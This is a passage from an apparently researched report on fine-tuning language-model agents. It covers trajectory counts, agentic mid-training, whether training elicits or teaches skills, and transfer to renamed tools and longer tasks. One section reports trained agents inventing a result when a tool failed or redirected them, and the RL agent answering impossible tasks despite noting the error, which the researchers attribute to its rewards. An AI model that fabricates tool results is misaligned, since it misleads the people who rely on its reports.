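| Shen and colleagues' tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 30.0% |
| Shen and colleagues' tasks | GLM-4.5-Air | 4,933 | 38.5% |
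| Same kind of data, with reasoning | GLM-4.5-Air | 4,200 | 41.0% |
| Same kind of data, reasoning removed | GLM-4.5-Air | 4,200 | 23.0% |

Missing reasoning is the most convincing explanation. Removing the teacher's reasoning and keeping only its tool calls lowered the score by 18 points and left the model slightly worse than with no training. When Jain and colleagues did the same with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the score fell by only four points. Qwen3-32B may rely on reasoning before it acts, and demonstrations without reasoning may train it to stop. Together AI's disappointing RL run with reasoning switched off is consistent with this explanation. But the SWE-smith trajectories include some written thoughts, so missing reasoning can be only part of the problem.

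The teacher also matters. GLM-4.5-Air and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have similar scores on the benchmark, but the student scored 8.5 points higher when GLM-4.5-Air was the teacher. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to GLM-4.5-Air's longer and more elaborate reasoning. Companies that sell access to closed models often hide the full reasoning, so a student may see only an abbreviated version. Changing the tasks while keeping Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher added almost five points.

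Context length explains less. About 23% of SWE-smith trajectories are longer than the limit used in training, and careless cutting can do harm. In a separate test with 3,000 trajectories, training on randomly chosen trajectories that had to be cut gave a score of 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for trajectories that fitted. But Qwen3-32B reached 46.6% under the same limit with 16,000 of Shen and colleagues' trajectories, so the limit can't explain its 25% score. A longer context may still have helped Kimi-Dev, which its developers trained with a 64,000-token context and tested with 128,000.

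Shen and colleagues suspect that SWE-smith's method was unintentionally tuned to the Qwen2.5 family. Kimi-Dev, which belongs to that family, is also trained for long reasoning and learned very well from the same trajectories, so reasoning models can benefit from them. Qwen3-32B can also learn from Claude, as Together AI brought it to just under 40% with a different set of Claude's runs. The poor result seems specific to this combination of data, model and settings.

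Qwen3-32B needed fewer demonstrations than the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to reach a given score, mainly because it started with a higher one. With 400 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air, it reached 33.5%, compared with the 28.2% that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached with 500 in the SWE-smith project. But Qwen3-32B gained only 9 points, while the older model gained about 21. Increasing the number of trajectories from 400 to 16,000 raised Qwen3-32B's score by another 13 points, or about 2.5 per doubling, which is no faster than the older models improved.

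### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

These results could mean that fine-tuning **elicits** a skill the model already has, or that it **teaches** a skill the model lacks. The test score before training doesn't distinguish the two, because a model that has never used a skill it has looks the same as a model without it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. Their quantity, excess description length (EDL), estimates how much useful information a model takes from its training data:

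$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\Big]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum adds up how much higher the model's loss was during training than at the end.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 5 bits per example and end with a loss of 1. The first has a loss of 5 bits on its first two examples and 1 on every example after that, so its EDL is 4 + 4 = 8 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, averaging 2 bits above its final loss, so its EDL is about 2,000 bits. Both improved by the same amount, but the first needed very little information to do it, which suggests that it already had the skill.

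If fine-tuning elicits a skill the model already has, the score should jump after a few examples and then level off. A better reasoner should need fewer examples, and it shouldn't matter much whether every demonstration is correct. If fine-tuning instead teaches the skill, the score should keep rising as the data cover more situations. Donoway and colleagues compare this kind of learning to collecting a full set of coupons. If a task requires 100 separate pieces of knowledge and each example shows one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all.

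A model can learn an output format very quickly, even when it learns the underlying skill slowly. An agent may therefore improve a great deal after a few trajectories because it has learned to write valid tool calls. This early jump would look like elicitation, even though the format was new to the model.

### Tests of the two readings

Outside agent training, there is good evidence that a little training can elicit large gains. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to real language models and reports that a single example can sometimes unlock much of a model's best performance. Its controlled experiments link this to what the model already knew. Teaching a skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information than eliciting it. The tasks it describes include arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning, but not long runs with tools.

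*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits the number of weights that training can change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fine-tuned models. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, which is far too little to store a complex skill. But half was the largest recovery, and the result might not extend to operating a scaffold.

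In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions that require a search tool, using either RL or SFT on worked examples. They then gave each model 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five rounds of searching. If a model never solves a question in 64 attempts, it plausibly can't solve it.

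| Questions solved at least once, out of 100 | Untrained | SFT | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

A question in the last group might ask for the nationality of a film's director, so the model has to find out who directed the film before it can search for that person. With RL, the model became able to solve five more questions and lost the ability to solve one, while with SFT it gained three and lost seven. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model new abilities.

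The numbers are too small to establish this. If RL had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about a fifth of the time. On the mathematics questions, which served as a control, the model gained three and lost three after RL. A question that the untrained model answers correctly 1% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so the untrained model may already have had some of the "new" abilities but rarely shown them.

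In their own analysis, the mechanism looks closer to elicitation. They found that RL mainly made the model favour strategies it already had, and that most of the improvement was in how it used the search results. What it searched for changed little.

The comparison between RL and SFT gives stronger evidence. On the same questions, RL solved nine that SFT didn't, and SFT solved only one that RL didn't. Chance would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. But the SFT examples came from the dataset's annotations, not from a capable agent's runs, so they may have been poor demonstrations. The result therefore doesn't show that imitating a good teacher would reduce what an agent can do.

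For coding agents, some of the best evidence for elicitation comes from incorrect demonstrations. Shen and colleagues had a teacher model make a change to a project and describe it, then try to reproduce the change from the description alone. With up to 7,400 trajectories, they found no significant benefit from training only on the runs that reproduced the change. Runs that reproduced none of the original lines worked about as well, so students evidently weren't learning correct fixes from them. Shen and colleagues suggest that early training mostly teaches a model to navigate a project and turn an intention into an edit, and that correct solutions may matter more once it can do that.

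Kimi-Dev's results fit a mix of the two readings. The RL version could already fix many bugs when a program gave it the right files, and 100 trajectories were enough for it to use much of that skill in the agent loop. This looks like elicitation, plus some quick learning of the tool format. The slower gains from the remaining trajectories look more like teaching, perhaps of situations that are too rare for 100 examples to cover. Calculating EDL separately for the tool-call format and for the agent's decisions could check this, but none of these studies includes that calculation for a coding agent.

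## Were the starting models already partly trained as agents?

Kimi-Dev needed only 100 trajectories to match its base model's best score, but it had already been trained on billions of tokens of text that imitates reasoning and agents at work. Many of the models in the small-sample studies had similar earlier training, so the trajectory counts in those studies probably understate how many a model with no agentic data would need. A developer who wanted to withhold agentic training would presumably leave agentic data out of every stage, not only the last one.

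### Agentic data in earlier training

At Moonshot AI, Yang and colleagues mid-trained Kimi-Dev on about 150 billion tokens from three sources:

- about 50 billion tokens of real code changes, rewritten in the fixed steps of the Agentless method
- about 20 billion tokens of commits from pull requests (changes that programmers propose to a project)
- about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text with reasoning and agentic interaction, which the model read four times

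The repetition brings the synthetic text to 80 billion tokens, more than half of the total. Even if only a tenth of that was agent runs, the model had already trained on about 8 billion tokens of agent runs, roughly a thousand times the 8.4 million tokens of demonstrations it needed afterwards.

The same problem affects LIMI, which trained GLM-4.5 on 78 trajectories. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built the research agent AgentFounder at Alibaba, note that GLM-4.5's mid-training had included synthetic agent trajectories.

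Newer open models have been through much larger stages of this kind. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, summarises what other developers have disclosed. Alibaba mid-trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on trillions of tokens, including both pull requests and agent runs. GLM-5's mid-training used about 1.55 trillion tokens, including 160 billion built from about 10 million bug reports paired with fixes. Developers rarely explain how they built or weighted this data, so outsiders can't tell how many agent runs a given model was trained on.

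The evidence for other starting models is indirect. Tencent's *Youtu-LLM* (2025) left Google's Gemma 3 4B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B out of some agent tests because those models have no built-in way to call tools, but it could include Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Qwen3-32B's fairly high starting score on SWE-bench Verified also suggests some earlier agent training, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's low starting score suggests much less.

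### A reasoning model without tool use

Yandex, a Russian technology company, came close to directly testing the effect of withholding agentic data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a model that the company trained from scratch, ending with 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agentic data. In early experiments with that last stage, the team used hard standalone reasoning problems without tool use. It then applied the same agentic SFT to the resulting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and to one of Alibaba's Qwen base models. The Yandex checkpoint did substantially worse than the Qwen model on most agentic benchmarks.

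The team then added two kinds of tool-use data. For the first, a pipeline generated working databases with tools for finding, creating, changing and deleting records, and a model carried out tasks in them. For the second, the team converted ordinary multi-step text into tool-use trajectories. After the same SFT, the new version came much closer to Qwen and matched or beat it on some tasks. Yandex's finding, mentioned earlier, that RL was steadier and more effective after agentic pretraining comes from a similar comparison, also with identical SFT.

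Yandex describes these results without giving scores for any of the comparisons. The first comparison was also with a different model family, Qwen, which has its own training data and architecture and fewer than half as many total parameters. Missing tool-use data may therefore not be the only reason for the difference. The improvement after adding tool-use data is better evidence, because both versions were Yandex's own.

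The scores that the company does give compare checkpoints from before and after the whole 280-billion-token stage, each with the same SFT on top.

| Test | What it measures | Before the stage | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL | Writing correct tool calls | 67.8% | 69.2% |
| τ²-bench | Simulated customer service | 69.1% | 73.8% |
| VitaBench | Tasks with users and services | 15.7% | 23.6% |
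| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 31.0% | 54.2% |

The training stage that preceded the 23-point rise on SWE-bench Verified included a great deal of mathematical and programming reasoning as well as agentic data, so the rise can't be credited to the agentic data alone. When Yandex tested its software-engineering data separately, the data added about 3 points on a software-engineering evaluation. A billion tokens of search runs added about 3 points on a browsing test. Reasoning may therefore account for most of the rise, although gains from separate experiments don't have to add up to the total.

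The checkpoint in the "before" column had apparently not been trained on any agent runs that Yandex added on purpose, and it had not been through the reasoning stage either. After SFT alone, it still scored 31% on SWE-bench Verified and came within two points of the later checkpoint at writing tool calls. So basic tool use seems easy to add late, while the extra stage helped much more on longer tasks.

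### The size of the gap

Four other projects ran a cleaner version of this experiment. They took one model, trained a copy of it on agentic data, and gave the original and the copy the same fine-tuning. If $n$ is the amount of fine-tuning and $s$ the score afterwards, the gap is

$$G(n) = s_{\text{with}}(n) - s_{\text{without}}(n)$$

For AgentFounder, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on about 300 billion extra tokens, much of it written without running any tools. They turned facts from the web into questions and had a model write a plan and a first tool call for each, without executing the call. They also reused old agent runs, including failed ones. A model proposed alternative actions at each step of a run, and the researchers rewrote the run as a series of choices among them, ending with whether the run had succeeded. They then fine-tuned both the original model and the further-trained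 one on three different sets of supervised fine-tuning data.

Tencent's *Youtu-LLM* is a 2-billion-parameter model whose last pretraining stage used 340 billion tokens, about 60% of them from trajectories. The term "trajectory" is broad here and includes mathematics solutions that involve no tools but are laid out as planning, action and reflection.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the smallest added stage, 20.3 billion tokens, in *MidTool*. They collected web pages, manuals and code, had a language model write tool-use exercises based on them, and added 1.8 billion tokens of complete agent runs. They then used 100,000 examples for SFT.

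Singhal and colleagues used two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which suit this question because their pretraining text contains almost no agent interactions. The researchers added a training stage that consists mostly of natural material from software projects, such as whole codebases, pull requests and build logs, with agent runs making up about a tenth.

| Study | Starting model | Added tokens | Test | Without | With |
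| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Su and colleagues, first SFT set | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | about 300 billion | BrowseComp | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| Su and colleagues, third SFT set | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | about 300 billion | BrowseComp | 24.5% | 38.8% |
| *Youtu-LLM* | Tencent's own, 2B | 340 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.3 billion | BFCL | 39.7% | 50.3% |
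| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.3 billion | BFCL | 47.6% | 51.1% |
| Singhal and colleagues | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | 100 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 59.7% | 63.5% |
| Singhal and colleagues | Nemotron 3.5 Super, 120B | 280 billion | DeepSWE benchmark | 11.7% | 15.7% |

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. DeepSWE here is the benchmark of long programming tasks, not Together AI's agent.

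These rows mostly show each study's better results. AgentFounder gained an average of about 6 points across four tests with each of the three SFT sets. *Youtu-LLM* gained 1.5 to 3 points on four other agent tests and lost 1.3 on BFCL.

The gaps are usually smaller than the gains from fine-tuning. Alibaba's released version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.5% on BrowseComp when Su and colleagues gave it tools. The base model scored 24.5% to 28.6% after only fine-tuning on their demonstrations, and the agentic stage raised the best result to 39.9%.

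### Agentic data or just more training

A copy of the model that goes through an extra stage of agent training has also trained for longer, so part of the gap may come from the longer training rather than the agent data. The AgentFounder and Youtu-LLM comparisons don't rule this out.

Jiang and colleagues checked by training the 4B model on 20 billion tokens of a general-purpose mid-training mix instead. After the same SFT, it scored 43.1% on BFCL, compared with 39.7% for no mid-training and 50.3% for the tool-use mix. General training accounts for about 3 of the 10.5 points, and the tool-use material for about 7. Without its synthetic exercises and agent runs, the tool-use mix scored 42.3%, no better than the general mix. On MCP-Universe, which tests models on real tool servers, the general mix reduced the share of tasks solved from 1.7% to zero, while the full tool-use mix raised it to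 5.0%. These percentages represent only a few tasks.

Singhal and colleagues ran the 100-billion-token stage on Lightning twice, with and without the agent runs in the text. After full SFT, the version without them scored 60.5% on SWE-bench Verified, less than a point above the model with no added stage, while the version with them scored 63.5%. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, the scores were 18.5% without the agent runs and 25.1% with them. The agent runs were a small share of the text but accounted for most of the gain. However, each comparison is a single training run, and the researchers warn that differences of a point or two may be noise.

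### Whether more fine-tuning closes the gap

A gap at one amount of fine-tuning can't distinguish suppression from delay. To show suppression, $G(n)$ has to stay large as $n$ grows.

Of the four projects with this design, only Singhal and colleagues varied the amount of added training. They fine-tuned every model on 33 billion tokens and on 100 billion, from a collection of about 430,000 trajectories. The table shows how many points the added stage contributed in each case, using the 100-billion-token stage for Lightning and the 280-billion-token stage for Super.

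| Model and test | Gap after 33 billion tokens | Gap after 100 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lightning, SWE-bench Verified | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Lightning, SWE-bench Multilingual | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| Lightning, Terminal-Bench | −2.0 | 2.2 |
| Super, SWE-bench Verified | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Super, SWE-bench Multilingual | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| Super, SWE-bench Pro | 0.1 | −2.1 |
| Super, DeepSWE benchmark | 6.0 | 4.0 |
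| Super, BrowseComp | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The two largest gaps shrank, one by more than half and the other by a third, but the gap on SWE-bench Verified grew for both models. Super's scores vary between runs by about one point on SWE-bench Verified and about two on the DeepSWE benchmark, so most of these changes are hard to interpret.

The same results show that tripling SFT can roughly make up for skipping the agentic stage. In seven of the eight rows, the model without the stage, given 100 billion tokens of SFT, came within a point of the score that the model with the stage reached after 33 billion, or beat it. At those token counts, Super scored 11.7% on the DeepSWE benchmark without the stage and 12.4% with it, and Lightning scored 55.9% and 56.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The exception is BrowseComp, where more SFT made both versions of Super worse. The extra 67 billion tokens of SFT are also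 fewer than the 100 or 280 billion in the agentic stage.

That looks like delay, but the few points of advantage that remain after 100 billion tokens of SFT might be permanent, at least with these demonstrations. Singhal and colleagues say that SFT was close to saturation at that level, so more of it would add little. The most direct test would have been to spend the added stage's tokens on longer SFT, which they didn't try. They also worry that very long SFT leaves a model less able to improve through RL.

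Evidence from the other projects is mixed. Kimi-Dev's early advantage on newer bugs and other programming languages shrank as demonstrations increased. Su and colleagues changed the make-up of the SFT data instead of the amount. Switching from their first data mix to their second narrowed the gap from 5.8 points to 1.0 on GAIA, a test whose questions require several tools, but widened it from 4.5 to 11.3 on BrowseComp. They used only 103 GAIA questions, so one point on that test is about one question.

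RL may widen the gap. In *MidTool*, RL after SFT increased the BFCL gap from 10.5 to 14.7 points for the 4B model and from 3.5 to 9.3 for the 8B model. RL slightly lowered the BFCL scores of the models without the tool-use stage, but raised their scores on τ²-bench. This fits Yandex's experience that RL was steadier after agentic pretraining. Nvidia's model kept a lead of about two or three points through an RL run of 20 updates, which was too short to show whether the lead would grow.

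The gain from agentic training also depends on the scaffold. Singhal and colleagues ran the fine-tuned Lightning models in OpenHands and in five other scaffolds. The agentic stage added 3.8 points in OpenHands, but in the others it raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified from 45.8% to 59.0%. Nearly all of that larger gain disappeared when they left out the agent runs. A withheld model could therefore seem to have almost caught up in one scaffold and still be far behind in another. An outsider might fix this by collecting demonstrations in more scaffolds, since the runs in Nvidia's added stage came from more than ten, but the study doesn't separate the effect of that variety from the effect of having more runs.

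### Adding the missing stage from outside

Outsiders have already added such a stage to other companies' models. Moonshot trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Base on 150 billion tokens. Jiang and colleagues, at Snowflake and two American universities, trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 32 H200 processors and published the data and results. This takes much more computing than fine-tuning on a few thousand trajectories, but far less than pretraining.

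A short version of the stage may provide a good part of the benefit. When Su and colleagues increased the extra training from zero to 315 billion tokens, the average share of tasks their agent solved at least once in three attempts rose from 54.2% to 62.2%. The first 15 billion tokens accounted for 3.8 of those 8 percentage points. For Nvidia's Lightning, most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came in the first 100 billion of 500 billion tokens.

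Singhal and colleagues also format the agent runs as a chat and train only on the agent's own words and actions, exactly as in SFT. When they trained on the tool outputs as well, the score on SWE-bench Verified dropped from 37.8% to 27.5%. The agentic part of mid-training is close to a very large round of fine-tuning on lower-quality demonstrations, alongside a lot of natural text. An outsider who can collect enough agent runs can do that part themselves.

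The starting model may be the harder problem. Moonshot, Alibaba, Nvidia and *MidTool* all began with base models, which had not yet had their final training in reasoning and conversation. A developer that withholds agentic training might publish only the finished reasoning model. Training that model on billions of tokens of new text could damage the reasoning that makes it worth converting into an agent.

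In Nvidia's experiments, a 100-billion-token training stage at a high learning rate (the size of each training update) lowered Lightning's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 79.7% to 61.7%. The score fell even though a fifth of the text came from the model's original pretraining data, which the researchers had included to prevent such losses. A lower rate kept the score at 78.8%, but the model improved less as an agent. Outsiders usually won't have the original data. They could mix in public text, or reasoning that the finished model generates, but none of these studies tried that on a finished reasoning model.

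### What carries over to a model with no agentic data

The two smallest training sets, LIMI's 78 trajectories and Kimi-Dev's 100, were used on models already mid-trained on synthetic agent data, so neither is a fair estimate for a model without that mid-training. Kimi-Dev's base version, which needed the full set of demonstrations, is probably a better guide. However, it wasn't a strong reasoner, and a strong one might need fewer demonstrations.

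Results from thousands of demonstrations carry over better. Fu and colleagues' roughly 13,000 trajectories worked well on a Qwen2.5 base model, which probably had little earlier practice. Singhal and colleagues provide a cleaner case, in which SFT took Lightning to about 60% and Super to 72.9% without any agentic stage. Both models became competent bug-fixing agents despite the lack of agentic data in pretraining, though they were trained on several hundred thousand trajectories and it isn't known how few would have been enough.

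Evidence from RL alone is the least transferable to a reasoning model that has never called a tool, because it might not have the occasional successes that RL needs. Results from Yandex and *MidTool* suggest that RL on such a model might be less stable or less productive even after a warm start.

A lack of earlier agentic data seems most likely to matter on long tasks. After identical fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens, the version of Super with the agentic stage solved 15.7% of the DeepSWE benchmark, and the version without it solved 11.7%. The difference is four points, or about a third more tasks.

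## Do lightly trained agents cope with new tools and long tasks?

Nvidia's Super solved 72.9% of SWE-bench Verified after SFT alone, but only 11.7% of the much longer tasks in DeepSWE, so a score on one benchmark is evidently a poor predictor of how an agent will do on other tasks.

Light training carries over well to harder tasks of the same type, less reliably to the same tasks with different tools, and often hardly at all to new domains. Lightly trained agents also seem to be furthest behind the best agents on projects that take days instead of an hour.

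### Harder tasks of the same type

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in five simulated settings: an online shop, a quiz with a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world. They sorted the tasks in each setting into easy and hard by how well the 7B model did on them before this training.

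After training on only the easy shopping tasks, the 7B model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. On the household tasks, it rose from 21.4 to 89.7. Its score on the search quiz rose much less, from 10.4 to 21.1, but training on the hard questions themselves brought it only to 27.0. All of these tasks were short, with a limit of 20 turns.

Coding agents can also improve on projects they weren't trained on. Together AI kept every SWE-bench Verified project out of DeepSWE's training tasks, and the agent's score on the benchmark still rose by 19 points.

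### Renamed tools

Demonstrations may teach a model what a tool does, or only which words to write at which point. Either kind of learning gives the same score as long as the tools stay the same. To tell them apart, Gu, Li and colleagues renamed the actions in 16 environments from the AgentBench and AgentGym benchmarks (*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, 2026). The tasks and the effects of the actions didn't change, and the model still got a description of each action.

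One version replaced each action's name with a synonym, such as "press" for "click", and the other replaced it with a meaningless label. An agent that reads the descriptions should cope with both.

| Model | Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Shop (AgentBench) | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | Shop (AgentBench) | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
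| AgentLM-14B, fine-tuned | Shop (AgentBench) | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Shop (AgentGym) | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Shop (AgentGym) | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Science experiments | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Science experiments | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Household | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Household | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

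AgentLM is a family of Llama 2 models that the AgentTuning project fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories. Replacing the names with synonyms was enough to cut AgentLM-14B's score on the shopping tasks from 61.2 to 4.4, while GPT-3.5 did slightly better with the new names. The meaningless labels are a less clean test, at least on these tasks, because GPT-5-mini's score also collapsed with them.

Newer models kept more of what they had learned. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on AgentGym trajectories, and it gained more than 70 points in the shop whichever set of names was used. Qwen3-8B gained 26 points on the science experiments with the original names, but only 12 with synonyms and 9 with labels. In the household, it gained 5 points with the original names but lost more than 10 when they were changed.

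When "click" became "press" in the shop environment, a fine-tuned agent kept writing "click" out of habit, even though the environment listed the only valid actions. Models without the fine-tuning almost never used the old names.

Gu and colleagues also measured the habit by making every action available under both its old name and a synonym. If an agent uses the old name $n_{\text{old}}$ times and the new one $n_{\text{new}}$ times in each of $K$ tasks, its interface reliance is

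$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right)$$

An agent with no preference scores about 1. If an agent uses the old name nine times and the new one once in every task, it scores 10/2 = 5. In AgentBench's household environment, two sizes of AgentLM scored 15.5 and 9.9, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.96. But AgentLM scored about 1 in the shop, where renaming hurt performance most, so a preference for old names can't fully explain the harm.

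Stopping early may make the problem worse. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over one dataset and tested it on database tasks during training. At first, its score rose with the original names and fell with the new ones. The score with the new names recovered only later. Someone who tested only the original interface could easily stop training when the agent was most sensitive to a change of names.

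### Unexpected feedback

RL seems to make an agent less dependent on the surface details of its tools. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT and by RL on simple map queries and calculations, with 6,050 training examples and similar computing budgets. They then changed the tools and their outputs in ways the training had not included.

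In one test, a tool returned an instruction to use a different tool. The SFT agent tended to treat the reply as a success and invent a result, while the RL agent switched tools. The RL agent also coped better with misleading tool names and with changed calculation rules.

Both agents did badly when they had to use familiar tools in the reverse order. Both also tended to make up an answer when a necessary tool failed, making the task impossible. The SFT agent ignored the error message, while the RL agent mentioned the error but answered anyway. Lv and colleagues blame the RL agent's behavior on rewards designed as if every problem were solvable.

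Much of the damage from SFT was easy to repair. Lv and colleagues replaced 30% of the demonstrations with altered ones, which included renamed tools, redirected calls and fatal errors. After 800 training steps, this cut the loss of accuracy on redirected calls from 45 points to 5. The share of impossible tasks that the agent correctly refused rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Each kind of alteration mainly fixed its own kind of failure, so the method works best for changes the trainer anticipated.

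An agent trained on a small set of clean demonstrations is likely to be brittle because the demonstrations contain no surprises, not because there are few of them. Adding surprises to the demonstrations takes little effort.

### New domains

Xi and colleagues also tested each of their agents in the four settings where it hadn't trained. The table gives the 7B model's scores.

| Trained in | Shop | Search quiz | Crafting game | Household | Grid world |
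| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Shop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Search quiz | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting game | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised scores by an average of 41 points in the setting where the agents were trained and by 3.4 points in other settings. LIMI's small gains outside its own benchmark fit this pattern.

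The averages don't show some large gains and losses. The quiz agent gained 18 points in the shop, where it also has to write good search queries. The grid-world agent lost 18 points there. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on the list.

An outsider can make up for weak transfer by training the agent in each domain in turn. The 7B agent that trained in the shop and then in the crafting game scored 86.3 and 82.5, about as well as two agents each trained in only one of them. Covering more domains therefore takes more training, but the agent forgets little of what it learned earlier.

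Training in a single setting may transfer better if the setting is realistic and has many tools. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes RL in a simulated company where an agent handles customer support. It reports that this training improved a model by 7.4% on a retail customer-service test and by 4.5% on making several tool calls at once. The model also improved on Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks in 32 applications, including grading coursework and managing servers. The Toolathlon result is real evidence of wider transfer because those tasks are in new domains, while the retail test is still customer service.

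### Agent data without general data

Training only on agent runs can also make a model a worse agent. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that a Chinese research institute trained from scratch for mathematics and search. The team compared two ways of using the same kinds of fine-tuning data. Mixing general skills and agent runs throughout produced a better agent than teaching general skills first and then continuing on agent runs.

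The team concludes that fine-tuning only on agent data harms interaction because an agent also needs to follow instructions precisely and reason step by step. It gives no scores for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. In the final mixture, only 3.5% of about 4.9 million examples were agentic.

Outsiders who download a finished reasoning model and train it on trajectories are following the worse of the two schedules. They can still mix in public instruction data, which requires little beyond the extra computing.

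The same harm may appear in Gu and colleagues' results. After fine-tuning on AgentGym trajectories, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 100 to 32 on both a maze and the word game Wordle, even with the original action names. Both games reward careful deduction, and the demonstrations may have trained the model to reason less before it acts. This also seems to have happened when Shen and colleagues removed the reasoning from Qwen3-32B's training data.

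The finished ZGCM-1 has uneven abilities. It scored 75% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. It also found the right function in a compiled program on 31 of 50 tasks, while Qwen3-8B did so on 6. Yet it fixed only 2 of 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and completed 2 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although its training data included about 60,000 software-engineering trajectories.

Size is unlikely to be the only reason, since Tencent's 2-billion-parameter Youtu-LLM solved 17.7% of SWE-bench Verified. The test conditions may have contributed. The ZGCM team limited each turn to 1,024 tokens in the bug-fixing test, which is tight for a model that reasons before acting. The agent also had a single command-line tool, while many of its training trajectories came from a scaffold with a separate file editor. The team found that using different tool formats in training and testing substantially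 hurt performance.

### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of task length is the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it should complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. The agent itself usually works several times faster. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, which on a logarithmic time scale has the form

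$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a human time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It updated the measure that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

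METR's list of measured models through May 2026 includes none of the lightly trained agents, but their scores on harder benchmarks give a rough idea of how far they trail leading models. Ahmad and colleagues' best agent solved 36.8% of SWE-bench Pro, while leading models had reached 80.3% on the public part of that benchmark by the time OpenAI stopped recommending it. On Terminal-Bench, Nvidia's Lightning reached about 25% after its agentic stage and full SFT.

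GLM-5.2, a fully trained open-weight model from Zhipu, does far better. AI Beat (2026) reports that it scored 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 74.4% on FrontierSWE, where it scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Terminal-Bench scores aren't strictly comparable because they come from different versions of the benchmark, but the gap of more than 50 points is too large for the version difference to explain.

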